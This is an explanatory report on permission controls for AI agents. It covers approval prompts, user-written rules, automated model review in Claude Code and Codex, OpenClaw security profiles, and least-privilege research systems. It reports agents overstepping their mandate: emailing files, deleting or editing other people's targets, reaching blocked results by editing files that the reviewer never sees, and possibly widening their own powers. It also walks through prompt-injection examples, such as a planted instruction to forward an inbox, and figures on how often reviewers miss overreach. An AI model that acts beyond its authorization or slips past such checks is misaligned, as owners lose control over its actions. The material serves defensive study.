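Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports a survey by the industry analysts EMA. The 65% is a share of enterprises, not of agents or tasks, so a company that runs thousands of agent tasks a day could be counted because of a single event.

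Agents have so much unneeded access partly because the alternatives are inconvenient. A review of 290 public misuse reports across 13 agent frameworks, described by Rashidi, found that users routinely had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to their files and constantly approving its actions. Of the 39 security papers Rashidi surveyed, none that proposed access controls addressed overreach on benign tasks. The same controls could block an unwanted deletion whether an attacker or an overeager agent caused it, but their designers have mostly tested them against attackers.

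## Approval prompts and standing rules

Agent software can check an action after the model proposes it but before it runs. The software can show the owner an *approval prompt*, which is a request to allow or refuse the action, or have a second model review it. It can also apply rules that the owner wrote in advance, which allow a kind of action, forbid it, or require a prompt each time. These checks leave the agent's credentials unchanged, so an action that bypasses the checks can still use all the access those credentials give.

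### One email, decided three ways

Suppose an owner types "sort out the plans for my trip with Maria". The agent finds a booking confirmation on the owner's disk and proposes to email it to Maria, who is in the owner's contacts. The owner didn't ask for this but might welcome it, though the file also contains the owner's passport number.

With individual approval, the software holds the tool call and shows the owner the recipient and the file name. The email goes out if the owner allows it; otherwise, the model receives a notice and has to continue without sending it. The owner knows whether Maria should have the booking details, but may forget about the passport number unless the prompt mentions it.

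With model review, the software sends the proposed call and the owner's messages to a separate model, which judges whether "sort out the plans" covers sending this file to this person. If it approves, the email goes out without prompting the owner. If it objects, Claude Code and Codex block the call and tell the agent to find a safer way, while other designs pass the decision to the owner. Claude Code's reviewer does not receive what the agent's tools return, so it would have the file's name but not its contents.

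With standing rules, the owner decides in advance how the agent handles any action that sends information to other people. If the rule is "allow", the agent sends the email, and if it is "never", the agent blocks it. "Ask" only postpones the decision, because the owner gets the same prompt as with individual approval.

### An experiment with 113 people

People write standing rules before the agent starts work, with no task waiting, so these rules might seem likely to protect them best. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised the same simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day. Eleven actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for the day's stated goals. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge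 pass or reading the user's private messages.

The participants worked under one of three designs:

- *Individual approval* (34 people): the participant allowed or refused every action.
- *Model review* (44 people): Claude Sonnet 5 had judged every action before the study. It allowed eight of the necessary actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven overreaching ones.
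- *Standing rules* (35 people): the participant first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

| | Individual approval | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
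| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on rules and prompts | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Approval rate when a prompt showed an overreaching action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than individual approval and 14.5 points less than model review. Only the difference from individual approval remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The agent completed most of the necessary actions under all three designs.

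#### Why the rules protected so little

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The agent therefore prompted them for most decisions, and they approved most of the prompts. Of the 148 overreaching actions the agent carried out in this group, participants had approved 133 when prompted, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

The broad categories explain some of this preference for "ask". A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the airport ride, and an "allow" rule would have let the agent buy the lounge pass. Both actions involving private information were overreach, so a "never" rule for that category would not have blocked anything appropriate. But 23 of 35 participants, who couldn't know which actions were coming, still chose "ask" for it.

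The choice of "ask" does not explain why these participants approved more overreach than people who were prompted for everything. Perhaps writing rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk. A higher approval rate could also arise if the people who objected most strongly chose "never" and so saw fewer prompts. That would not explain why this group blocked the smallest share of overreach of the three, because that share includes the actions that "never" rules stopped.

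Yan's experiment can't test that explanation, because it didn't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. People who wrote rules also made some decisions earlier and in broader categories, and saw a different selection of prompts. After the initial random assignment, Yan recruited extra participants for the standing-rules group alone. The pattern was similar among the 94 people in the original sample, but only 16 of them had written rules.

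The comparison with model review also needs care because people, not the model, made every decision to refuse in this study. If the software had blocked everything the model flagged, it would have stopped all seven overreaching actions and three necessary ones.

Approving an overreaching action isn't always a mistake. Of the participants who were asked to approve each action individually, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but many people would appreciate. Once the user agrees, the action falls within the mandate. More worryingly, nearly half of the rule writers who received the prompt let the agent post publicly that they were traveling, compared with about a fifth of those who were asked about each action. No real money, data or home was at risk, so people might be more careful with their own accounts.

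#### Sorting unfamiliar tools

In the experiment, Yan had assigned every action to its category by hand. Real agents gain new tools all the time, so their software would have to categorize them itself. Yan built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and has Claude Sonnet 5 assign each tool to categories, using the tool's name, description and expected inputs.

Yan tested this on 100 tools that three people had labeled. The model's full set of action labels matched theirs exactly for 69% of the tools, and its main action matched for 90%. The test deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so ordinary ones may be easier to label.

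A wrong label can make a "never" rule fail without anyone noticing. When Yan simulated such rules, they missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4% of those they should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised the share of unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Most of the misses remained because the model had been confident in its wrong labels.

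The program also gives each tool one set of labels, whatever the agent does with it. This works for a tool that only sends email, but not for a shell. Yan concludes that the sorting is not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary by itself.

### What proposals and products offer

Yan's design is one of many attempts to give users control without constant prompts. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposals, most of them from research papers, and found three recurring aims:

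- *Little work for the user*: 12 proposals let people write rules in ordinary language, or predicted what they would want.
- *Formally defined rules*: 11 based their rules on formal methods, which leave less room for interpretation.
- *Deterministic enforcement*: 12 applied rules through ordinary code or the user's own decisions, so that a model's judgment could not change the outcome.

No proposal fully achieved all three aims. They conflict in practice because rules in ordinary language are easy to write but usually need a language model to interpret them. Only six proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

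Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude's chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex. Most relied on frequent prompts, and the main alternative was review by a model that users could barely see or control. Claude's chatbot offered the settings "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", it once created an email draft without asking, apparently because a model had inferred consent from the request. The chatbot had no setting that would prompt the user every time.

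ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by its permissions, but its agent mode had no permission settings for the remote browser it controlled and could open Gmail there without the approval chat mode required. Codex provided more information about its automated review, which was off by default. Users could turn the review off at any time, but while it was on, it applied to every tool in the session.

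Michael and Roesner could only observe these products from the outside, and they have changed since. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code now starts in *auto mode*, Anthropic's name for automated review, on every plan. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that most Claude apps would also use it by default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Many people will therefore rely on a model's review without choosing it.

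### Approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* is the tendency to stop paying attention to prompts after answering many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone doesn't prove inattention, since most of the proposed commands are probably harmless. Users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they examine some requests more closely, but a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command.

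Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue therefore seems to make people worse at refusing dangerous commands, but it can't be the whole explanation, because even early in a session about five in six testers approved the dangerous command. The testers had nothing to lose in the test environment, which may have lowered the refusal rate. The wording of prompts may matter too. Participants in Yan's study refused most overreaching actions when asked to approve each one individually, and their prompts described each action in plain language instead of showing a command. The two studies differ in too many other ways to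 tell whether the wording caused the difference.

Some prompts don't give people enough information to decide, however carefully they read them. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), the review of 290 misuse reports mentioned earlier, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompts were uninformative. Some reports involved both.

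*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, found that permission decisions depended on the risk of an action, whether it fit the task, and where the agent was running. The researchers advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. They also want users to be able to refuse one action without refusing the whole approach. If an owner only clicks "deny" when the agent asks to email Maria the booking confirmation, the agent can't tell whether it may still send her the dates or shouldn't contact her at all.

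People may also not notice that their supervision has stopped working. Participants in Yan's study reported high levels of control under all three designs, even though standing rules blocked less. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap among 36 people who checked a coding agent's work. They readily spotted faulty work when the automatic checks failed, but were often highly confident when they missed defects that caused no visible failure. Although these participants reviewed finished code rather than permission requests, both studies suggest that an owner's feeling of control is weak evidence of protection.

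The most serious consequence of too many prompts may be that users turn them off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips permission checks. OpenAI's paper *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that frustrated Codex users switch to "Full Access", which removes the sandbox as well as the prompts.

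### Automated review

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code lets an agent read files, edit files inside the project folder, and take actions covered by a narrow "allow" rule without review. For other actions, a reviewing model first makes a quick decision, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, it reasons at greater length before deciding. The software hides the agent's explanations from the reviewer so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user to step in.

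Codex starts with a sandbox and reviews only requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox and its rules stay the same. In an illustration based on OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and the other three reached the user.

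#### The developers' results

In early tests, Anthropic's reviewer blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent went too far while trying to help. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not clearly authorize overwriting the project's shared history.

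The reviewer did better on the commands from the experiment with paid testers, blocking 89%. But those commands were clearly dangerous, so it did not have to make the difficult judgment about consent that had caused most of its earlier misses. OpenAI's reviewer had similar results, denying 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach and approving 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and the riskiness of their work may have differed between modes, so the difference may not be due to the reviewer. In another test, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation of this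 result.

#### Tests with ambiguous requests

Independent researchers got much worse results when they made the user's wishes harder to determine. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests such as canceling "my stale job" on a shared computer system. Each environment contained permitted targets and similar ones that belonged to someone else or fell outside the request. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something.

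Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the permitted targets, partly because 36.8% of these actions were file edits, which were never sent to the reviewer. When the usual command for a task wasn't available, the agent often got the same effect by editing the file that listed the jobs or stored objects. The reviewer also missed 70.3% of the actions it did check.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing this figure directly with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic used real cases from its employees' work, while AmPermBench deliberately places permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

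*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in November with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and with Alibaba's Qwen Code. The reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the out-of-scope actions. Replacing the reviewer with a stronger model did not help Codex or Qwen Code. It appeared to help Claude Code only because the stronger model refused to complete its detailed reviews, and the software counted those refusals as blocks. Many acceptable actions were blocked too.

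The researchers found that 132 of these 143 actions counted as out of scope because of a limit that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. For example, the benchmark allowed an agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request did not mention ownership. The reviewers could not apply rules they had not been given, so the high miss rates partly reflect the benchmark's design. The miss rates are still a fair warning, since real users often leave out such details.

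When the researchers added a sentence stating the permitted scope, the reviewers missed far fewer of these actions and also blocked fewer acceptable ones:

| Test | Product | Unacceptable actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: real cases from employees | Claude Code | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic: clearly dangerous commands | Claude Code | 11% | Not reported |
| Trębacz and colleagues: artificial overreach | Codex | 9.7% | 0.9% |
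| Ji and colleagues: ambiguous requests | Claude Code | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Yang and colleagues: the same requests, newer versions | Claude Code | 54% | 37% |
| | Codex | 93% | 10% |
| | Qwen Code | 80% | 31% |
| Yang and colleagues: with the scope stated | Claude Code | 8% | 2% |
| | Codex | 20–26% | 3% |
| | Qwen Code | 20% | 2% |

The agents also behaved better: when all three repeated the 128 tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action. OverEager-Gen found a similar but less complete improvement with explicit consent. However, the scope statements in the repeated tasks came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, while an owner's own rules will have gaps.

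Clear rules did not remove every error. In one run with the scope stated, the Codex reviewer rated 30 medium-risk actions as having little authorization but still approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the effects would be small or reversible. A reviewer that weighs authorization against risk can let an agent exceed its authorization whenever the likely harm seems minor.

### Choosing between prompts, review and removal

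The case for approval prompts is that a well-timed question can reveal a limit the owner never stated, which neither a better model nor a longer record of the session can do. Owners are more likely to answer carefully if prompts are rare, appear before actions that are hard to undo, and describe the effects of those actions. In a study described by Salerno and colleagues, 48 participants preferred confirming actions at points during a task to confirming them all at the end.

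Automated review makes more sense for frequent, routine actions, where people are least likely to read each prompt. Fatigue doesn't affect it during long sessions, and it is a clear improvement for someone who would otherwise turn off all checks. Anthropic concedes that it is "arguably a regression" for users who examine every action carefully, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

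Automated review is no better than approval prompts at stopping a permitted user who intends harm, because a reviewer that checks for the user's consent will find it. Developers can make the reviewer block some actions even when the user consents. Claude Code's reviewer, for example, is designed never to approve sending secrets or private code to outside destinations. But the user can still leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

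Removing a power from an agent works even when the user is inattentive or the model misjudges. In Yan's study, "never" rules stopped every action they covered, including 31 overreaching actions and 11 necessary ones. The main argument against removal is that blocking necessary actions makes the agent less useful. A "never" rule is weaker than withholding the credential if the agent can perform the same action another way.

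An owner should therefore first remove powers the agent's work never requires, and use prompts or review for the rest. For an agent that regularly sends files to a few people, Yan suggests a narrower rule that allows messages to those recipients and requires approval for anyone new. This would spare the owner prompts for regular contacts, but if Maria were on the list, the agent would send her the passport number without asking.

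## Security profiles and how they limit an agent

A *security profile* is a named bundle of permission settings that an operator applies to an agent as a whole. With a profile, the operator decides before any task starts which powers the agent will have. A complete one settles six things:

- *Tools*: which operations the agent may call.
- *Files*: which folders it can read and which it can change.
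- *Network*: which websites and services it can contact.
- *Commands*: whether it can run programs, and whether they run in a sandbox.
- *People*: who may give it instructions.
- *Credentials*: which accounts it can use, and with what rights.

OpenClaw spreads a security profile's limits over several settings. `tools.profile` sets only the base list of tools. The agent's credentials depend on which accounts the owner has connected, so no ready-made profile can narrow them.

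### How a profile applies to a tool call

Suppose a friend in a group chat asks a restricted agent to delete photos. OpenClaw first checks whether the friend may instruct the agent. It then removes every forbidden tool and describes the rest to the model. If the shell and file tools are gone, the model has no tool that could delete them, however the friend words the request. If the shell remains, the command rules determine whether the deletion may run, and the sandbox determines whether it can reach the photos. If the photos are in an online account, the service finally checks whether the credential permits the deletion.

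The list of tools can also depend on who sends a request. OpenClaw's *Configuration* describes a setting, `toolsBySender`, that could give file tools to the owner and deny them to everyone else. It works best with account identifiers, since people can change their display names. But the restriction depends only on the sender, so the model keeps the owner's tools while it reads other people's messages on the owner's behalf.

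A list of allowed tools is a coarse limit. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege at five levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the call, what details the call may contain, how much data comes back, and how much authority a sub-agent receives. Allowing the `message` tool covers the first level but doesn't restrict who receives a message or what it contains.

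### Why allow lists cope better with new tools

A profile that denies by default follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, which helps when tools change. For example, OpenClaw's developers renamed the image inspection tool from `image` to `view_image`. A deny list that names `image` won't block the renamed tool until the list is updated, and OpenClaw has a repair command for this. An allow list that includes neither name blocks the tool under both names without any repair.

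Deny lists also fail when two tools do similar work. Denying `write` does not deny `apply_patch`, which also changes files. Operators can reduce this problem by denying a whole group, such as `group:fs` for the file tools. Denying a group also blocks tools added to it later, as happened when the developers put the `openclaw` tool, which requests changes to the installation, in an existing group. A new tool would still become available if the operator had not denied its group.

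OpenClaw's ready-made `messaging` and `coding` tool profiles also allow all tools from any Model Context Protocol (MCP) server that the owner configures. MCP is a standard that many connectors use to link agents to outside tools through programs called MCP servers. If the owner adds a server for a smart home, an agent on the `messaging` profile could gain a tool that unlocks the front door, with no change to its profile. An allow list with exact tool names prevents this.

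A newer setting, `gatewayPolicy`, is stricter. It accepts only exact tool names, with no groups or wildcards, and if a tool offers several actions, the operator must also list the permitted ones. All other tools and actions stay unavailable, even in conversations the owner starts, until someone edits the policy and restarts the Gateway.

### The hardened baseline, line by line

OpenClaw's *Hardened baselines* contains a configuration that owners can copy and then loosen for agents they trust. It is meant for an agent that people reach by chat:

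| Setting | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway on `loopback`, with a token | Admits only programs on the same machine that have the token | Chat messages, which have their own rules |
| `dmScope: "per-channel-peer"` | Gives each sender on each chat service a separate history | Senders still share the agent's tools |
| `profile: "messaging"` | Cuts the built-in tools to 16 | All tools from configured MCP servers |
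| Deny list: automation, shell and file groups, plus two session tools | Cuts the built-in tools to 13 and prevents the agent from starting sub-agents | `message` can still write to other conversations |
| `fs.workspaceOnly` | Confines file tools to the workspace | Nothing, while the file tools are off |
| `exec`: `deny` and `always` | Blocks shell commands on the host | Nothing, while the shell is off |
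| `elevated`: off | Closes the route for running commands outside a sandbox | The baseline sets up no sandbox |
| `sessions.visibility: "agent"` | Limits the session tools to this agent's conversations | Other people's conversations with the same agent |
| `agentToAgent`: off | Stops ordinary contact between agents | Contact through shared files or accounts |
| WhatsApp: `pairing` and `requireMention` | Ignores unknown senders until approval, and ignores group messages that don't mention the agent | Other chat services keep their own defaults |

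Several lines are redundant while the configuration is intact. The `messaging` profile already leaves out the shell, the deny list also forbids it, and the `exec` rule would block commands anyway. The redundancy matters when someone loosens one line. If an operator switches the profile to `coding`, the deny list still removes the shell. If the operator also takes the shell group off the deny list, the `exec` rule still blocks commands. If the operator then relaxes the first half of that rule, `always` still requires a person to approve every command. OpenClaw now prefers a single `mode` setting for commands, but no mode matches the rule's two older fields, so the baseline keeps them.

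The baseline keeps session histories separate but still leaves the agent with tools that list and read sessions. When session visibility is set to `agent`, the model can apparently use these tools to look up what one person told it while answering another. The stricter value, `self`, limits the tools to the current conversation.

The July 2026 version of the baseline lacked the lines on session visibility and contact between agents. At that time, OpenClaw's default settings limited the session tools to the current conversation and those it had started. The default now covers every conversation on the Gateway, so an owner who copied the July version and later updated OpenClaw may now have a more exposed agent.

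An owner has to add two settings, `allowWithinProvider: false` and `allowAcrossProviders: false`, to confine `message` to the current conversation. Without them, a neighbor the owner has approved for questions about parking could ask the agent to write to the owner's other contacts.

The same page also has a shorter "secure baseline", which is easy to confuse with the hardened one. It includes the Gateway and WhatsApp lines but has no limits on tools and no separate histories. It keeps strangers out but does not restrict what the agent can do for the people it admits.

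### Three example agents

OpenClaw also publishes examples of three agents that could run on one Gateway:

| | Personal | Family | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off | Every session | Every session |
| Files | Whatever the owner's computer account can open | Its own workspace, read-only | None |
| Shell commands | Yes, by default without prompts | No | No |
| Allowed tools | No limits in the example | `read` | Session tools and four chat services |

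An operator can sandbox every session or every session except the owner's main one. The second option covers group chats but leaves the most powerful session on the host. A separate setting determines whether sandboxed sessions can read or change the agent's workspace. OpenClaw also blocks some sensitive folders, including `.ssh`, from being mounted in the sandbox.

The personal agent is OpenClaw with its default settings. It may also be able to widen its own powers. In a session where the owner has explicitly chosen full access, OpenClaw lets the agent install plugins and configure services through the `openclaw` tool, even if the operator has denied it the shell and file tools. Setting `autoApproveChanges` to `false` puts these changes back under human review.

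The family agent has the clearest design. Its allow list has one entry, so its deny list is only a backup. It can answer questions from the files in its workspace, such as a boiler manual, but cannot look anything up online. Anyone allowed to message it can ask for anything in those files, so the owner should keep private files out of the workspace.

The public example is less consistent. OpenClaw advises denying `sessions_spawn` and `sessions_send` to any agent that handles untrusted content, yet the public agent, which presumably reads strangers' messages, has both. Its allow list includes Discord, Slack, Telegram and WhatsApp but not `message`, the only messaging tool in the current tool groups, so an owner should test whether the agent can send anything beyond its replies. Its deny list still contains the old tool name `image`, but this does no harm because the allow list would block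 the renamed tool anyway.

If all three agents run on one Gateway, the family agent's sandbox doesn't hide the family's conversations from the personal agent. A setting in the public example narrows this access for most sessions, but the owner's main session is exempt.

OpenClaw's documentation gives conflicting defaults for `apply_patch`. One page states that the tool can change files only inside the workspace unless the operator decides otherwise. The more recent page on session modes states that it can change files outside the workspace by default. An operator who wants the limit should set it explicitly.

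### Why commands run without approval

OpenClaw has two basic controls for shell commands. The first, `security`, can block all commands, allow only listed ones, or allow everything. The second, `ask`, determines when a person must approve a command. On the host computer, the defaults are `full` and `off`, so the agent can run any command without asking for approval.

The developers call this "intentional UX" for an agent with one trusted operator. The operator asked for the work and could type the same commands, so an approval prompt would not protect anyone from the operator. The developers describe approvals as a guard against commands the operator did not intend, and advise adding them when an owner's situation calls for it. Approval fatigue partly supports this position.

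An agent with a trusted operator can still read untrustworthy content. OpenClaw's security guide warns that web pages, emails and attachments can carry hostile instructions even if only the owner can message the agent. A trusted owner's agent can also overreach, as Summer Yue's did.

Eykholt and colleagues, who analyzed OpenClaw's code as of February 2026, report that the agent usually runs with all the rights of its owner's computer account. It can change its own program files and settings, so a planted instruction could in theory make it turn off its own protections. They consider this a consequence of letting an agent act as the user, and they think no single fix will remove it. They also found OpenClaw's layered rules hard to understand, so most owners probably keep the defaults.

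The case against the default is stronger for an agent that reads mail or browses the web. OpenClaw describes its defaults as "conservative", and for network access and unknown senders they mostly are. Its overview lists some exceptions, such as container installations, but not shell commands.

The `cautious` preset is a middle option. It allows commands on an approved list, prompts for approval of any others, and blocks those if nobody is available to answer.

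### Claude Code, Codex and ChatGPT

Claude Code and Codex combine permission modes and sandboxes differently from OpenClaw:

| | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual starting point | Commands run on the host without prompts | A second model reviews actions | Work stays in a sandbox, and leaving it needs approval |
| Prompts and sandbox | Separate settings | Separate settings | "Full Access" removes both |

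Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops for approval before most file edits, shell commands and network access. Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands works independently of the permission mode, so a user can turn off approval prompts and still keep those commands out of private folders.

Claude Code also limits how auto mode can be turned on. According to Anthropic, it ignores attempts to select the mode from settings files inside a project's folder. This presumably prevents a downloaded project from relaxing the checks on the agent that opens it.

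When OpenClaw runs Codex with automated review, it typically puts Codex in a sandbox where it can write to the workspace, lets it request approval, and has a model review the requests. According to OpenClaw, these settings replace any looser combination the owner had chosen, including one with no approval prompts and no sandbox.

ChatGPT's agent mode is closer to a consumer product and uses a remote browser that prevents it from accessing files on the user's computer. The browser had no permission settings when Michael and Roesner tried it, so any limit on what the agent can do in an account the user logs in to has to come from the account itself.

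### A household agent

Suppose a family wants an agent to read their shared calendar and post the day's appointments in the family chat every morning. An owner can derive its profile by asking what each part of the task needs:

- *Reading the calendar* needs one tool from a calendar connector.
- *Posting the reminder* needs `message`.
- *Starting at seven every morning* needs no tool, because the owner can create the schedule by hand.

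The agent needs no files, shell, browser or web search. Family members can instruct it after the owner approves them. OpenClaw's tool groups contain 54 built-in tools, and suppose the calendar connector adds four, for reading, creating, changing and deleting events. The count then falls as the profile gets narrower:

| Configuration | Built-in tools | Calendar tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| `full` profile | 54 | 4 | 58 |
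| `coding` profile | 39 | 4 | 43 |
| `messaging` profile | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Hardened baseline | 13 | 4 | 17 |
| Baseline plus a household allow list | 1 | 1 | 2 |

These counts leave out a few tools that appear only in particular setups. In May 2026, according to an older edition of OpenClaw's *Configuration*, the setup program gave new local installations the `coding` profile. That profile is far too broad for this family, with 39 built-in tools, yet it lacks `message`, which they need. The hardened baseline is much closer to what they need, but under it the agent could still delete every event in the calendar.

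#### Separate accounts

The agent's credential should be as narrow as its list of allowed tools. The owner can create a calendar account for the agent and share the family calendar with it as read-only. The service will then reject any change the agent tries to make, even if someone later widens the allow list by mistake. If the token leaks, it gives access to one calendar instead of the owner's whole account. The service can also distinguish the agent's actions from the owner's, which helps if the family has to work out who caused a problem.

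OpenClaw suggests giving the assistant its own phone number to keep the owner's personal conversations private. If that number is only in the family group chat, the agent has few other people to write to. OpenClaw's own limit on `message` depends on a current conversation, which a scheduled job may not have.

Separate accounts have drawbacks too. Someone has to pay for the extra number, maintain two more logins, and remember to share each new calendar with the agent.

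#### What the family gives up

With this profile, the agent must refuse many reasonable requests:

- "Move the dentist to Thursday" needs permission to change events.
- "When should we leave, given the traffic?" needs web access.
- "Tell Grandma we're running late" needs permission to write outside the family chat.
- "Send us the letter from school" needs access to files.
- "Remind me at five" needs the scheduling tool.

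OpenClaw lets only the owner use the scheduling tool, whatever the configuration. For the owner, `gatewayPolicy` can allow simple reminders while forbidding scheduled jobs that run shell commands.

The ability to add events is probably the first thing a family will miss. The owner could allow the tool that creates events and withhold the one that deletes them, but the agent's account would then need editing rights, which on Google Calendar include deletion. The list of allowed tools would be the only safeguard against the agent misunderstanding a request and clearing the calendar. A family that adds only a few events a week may be better off continuing to type them in.

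### Systems that derive narrower permissions automatically

Few owners will work through a list like this for every task. Researchers have built systems that derive the limits from the task, from a service's permissions, or from the code the agent runs.

In *Progent*, a language model turns the user's request into rules about which tools the agent may call and with what arguments. Ordinary code blocks every call that no rule allows. As the agent learns more, the model proposes changes to the rules. The system applies a change automatically only if it allows no call that the old rules blocked. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks this. Any expansion needs approval, either from a person or under a rule chosen in advance.

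In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on the chat service Slack. The agent now needs permission to read mail and post to Slack, which is an expansion of the policy. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the system limits posting to that name without anyone's approval. One of the messages then contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. Even if the model that writes the rules follows this instruction, permission to send email counts as another expansion, which the approver can refuse.

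Shi, He and colleagues (2025) tested *Progent* on two collections of tasks that contain attacks. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% in the first and from 70.3% to 3.9% in the second, and the researchers report that the agents remained useful. Only 6% of policy updates in the first collection needed approval, which is few enough for a person to read with some care, though the protection still depends on whether that person decides correctly.

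These results measure defense against planted instructions, not against insiders. *Progent* builds its first policy from the user's request, so a permitted user who asks for someone else's letters would get a policy that lets the agent read them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent controls only tool calls, so no rule applies if an attacker makes the agent include false information in its written answer.

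MiniScope treats least privilege as an optimization problem. It arranges permissions in a hierarchy and uses a solver to find the smallest set that covers the task. For the household agent, the solver should select permission to read the calendar over permission to edit it.

However, a task may have no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. For 3.2% of the Google tasks and roughly a third of those for Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's interface to mail, files and other services, there were two or more minimal sets, each allowing different operations. Rating permissions by risk did not reliably settle the choice. Microsoft's scale gives the same rating to a permission that reaches the addresses of 355 operations and one that reaches the addresses of 11. Choosing the less harmful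 set still requires a person or an extra rule.

Other systems limit the software that an agent uses. *AgentBound* (2025) gives each MCP server a manifest listing the resources it needs, and runs the server in a container that blocks everything else. In its example, an agent writes documentation using one server that can only read the code and another that can only contact the documentation website. An attacker who changes a tool's description therefore can't make the servers send the code elsewhere. Developers don't have to change existing servers, but someone has to write an accurate manifest for each one.

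*SkillScope* (2026) applies a similar idea to skills, which may include code as well as instructions. It represents a skill as a graph of possible actions, compares them with the user's current task, and restricts any action the task does not permit or need. This is finer-grained than judging whether a whole skill is malicious, since a skill for organizing photos might upload copies that this user never wanted without being malicious.

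Another approach is to train the model to use no more authority than a task needs. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports that in an earlier benchmark, models often chose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, especially after a temporary failure. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), training raised the share of 500 tasks that an agent completed safely from 64.36% to 98.48%. Successful runs in which it used excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. The researchers recommend using such training alongside outside controls, because the model can still make mistakes on unfamiliar tasks.

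It is hard to say which of these systems an ordinary owner would tolerate. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that the field has no agreed way to evaluate them. It proposes measuring false refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. An owner would probably soon switch off a system that stopped every attack but refused one in five ordinary requests.

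### What a profile cannot stop

A profile can't prevent the misuse of a permission that the task requires. The household agent has to read the calendar and write to the family chat. Anyone the owner has approved can ask it when the house will be empty, and a teenager could have it announce a false appointment. An instruction planted in a calendar invitation could do the same. The narrow profile limits the damage to what the calendar reveals and what a message can do, but that damage may still be serious for someone hiding their movements from a former partner.

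A profile also does not restrict the operator who controls it. In OpenClaw, a single preset named `yolo` allows any shell command without prompts. The agent's calendar account would remain read-only after such a change because the calendar service enforces that limit, but the owner can remove it too by sharing the calendar again with editing rights.

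## Configuration review and what it can find

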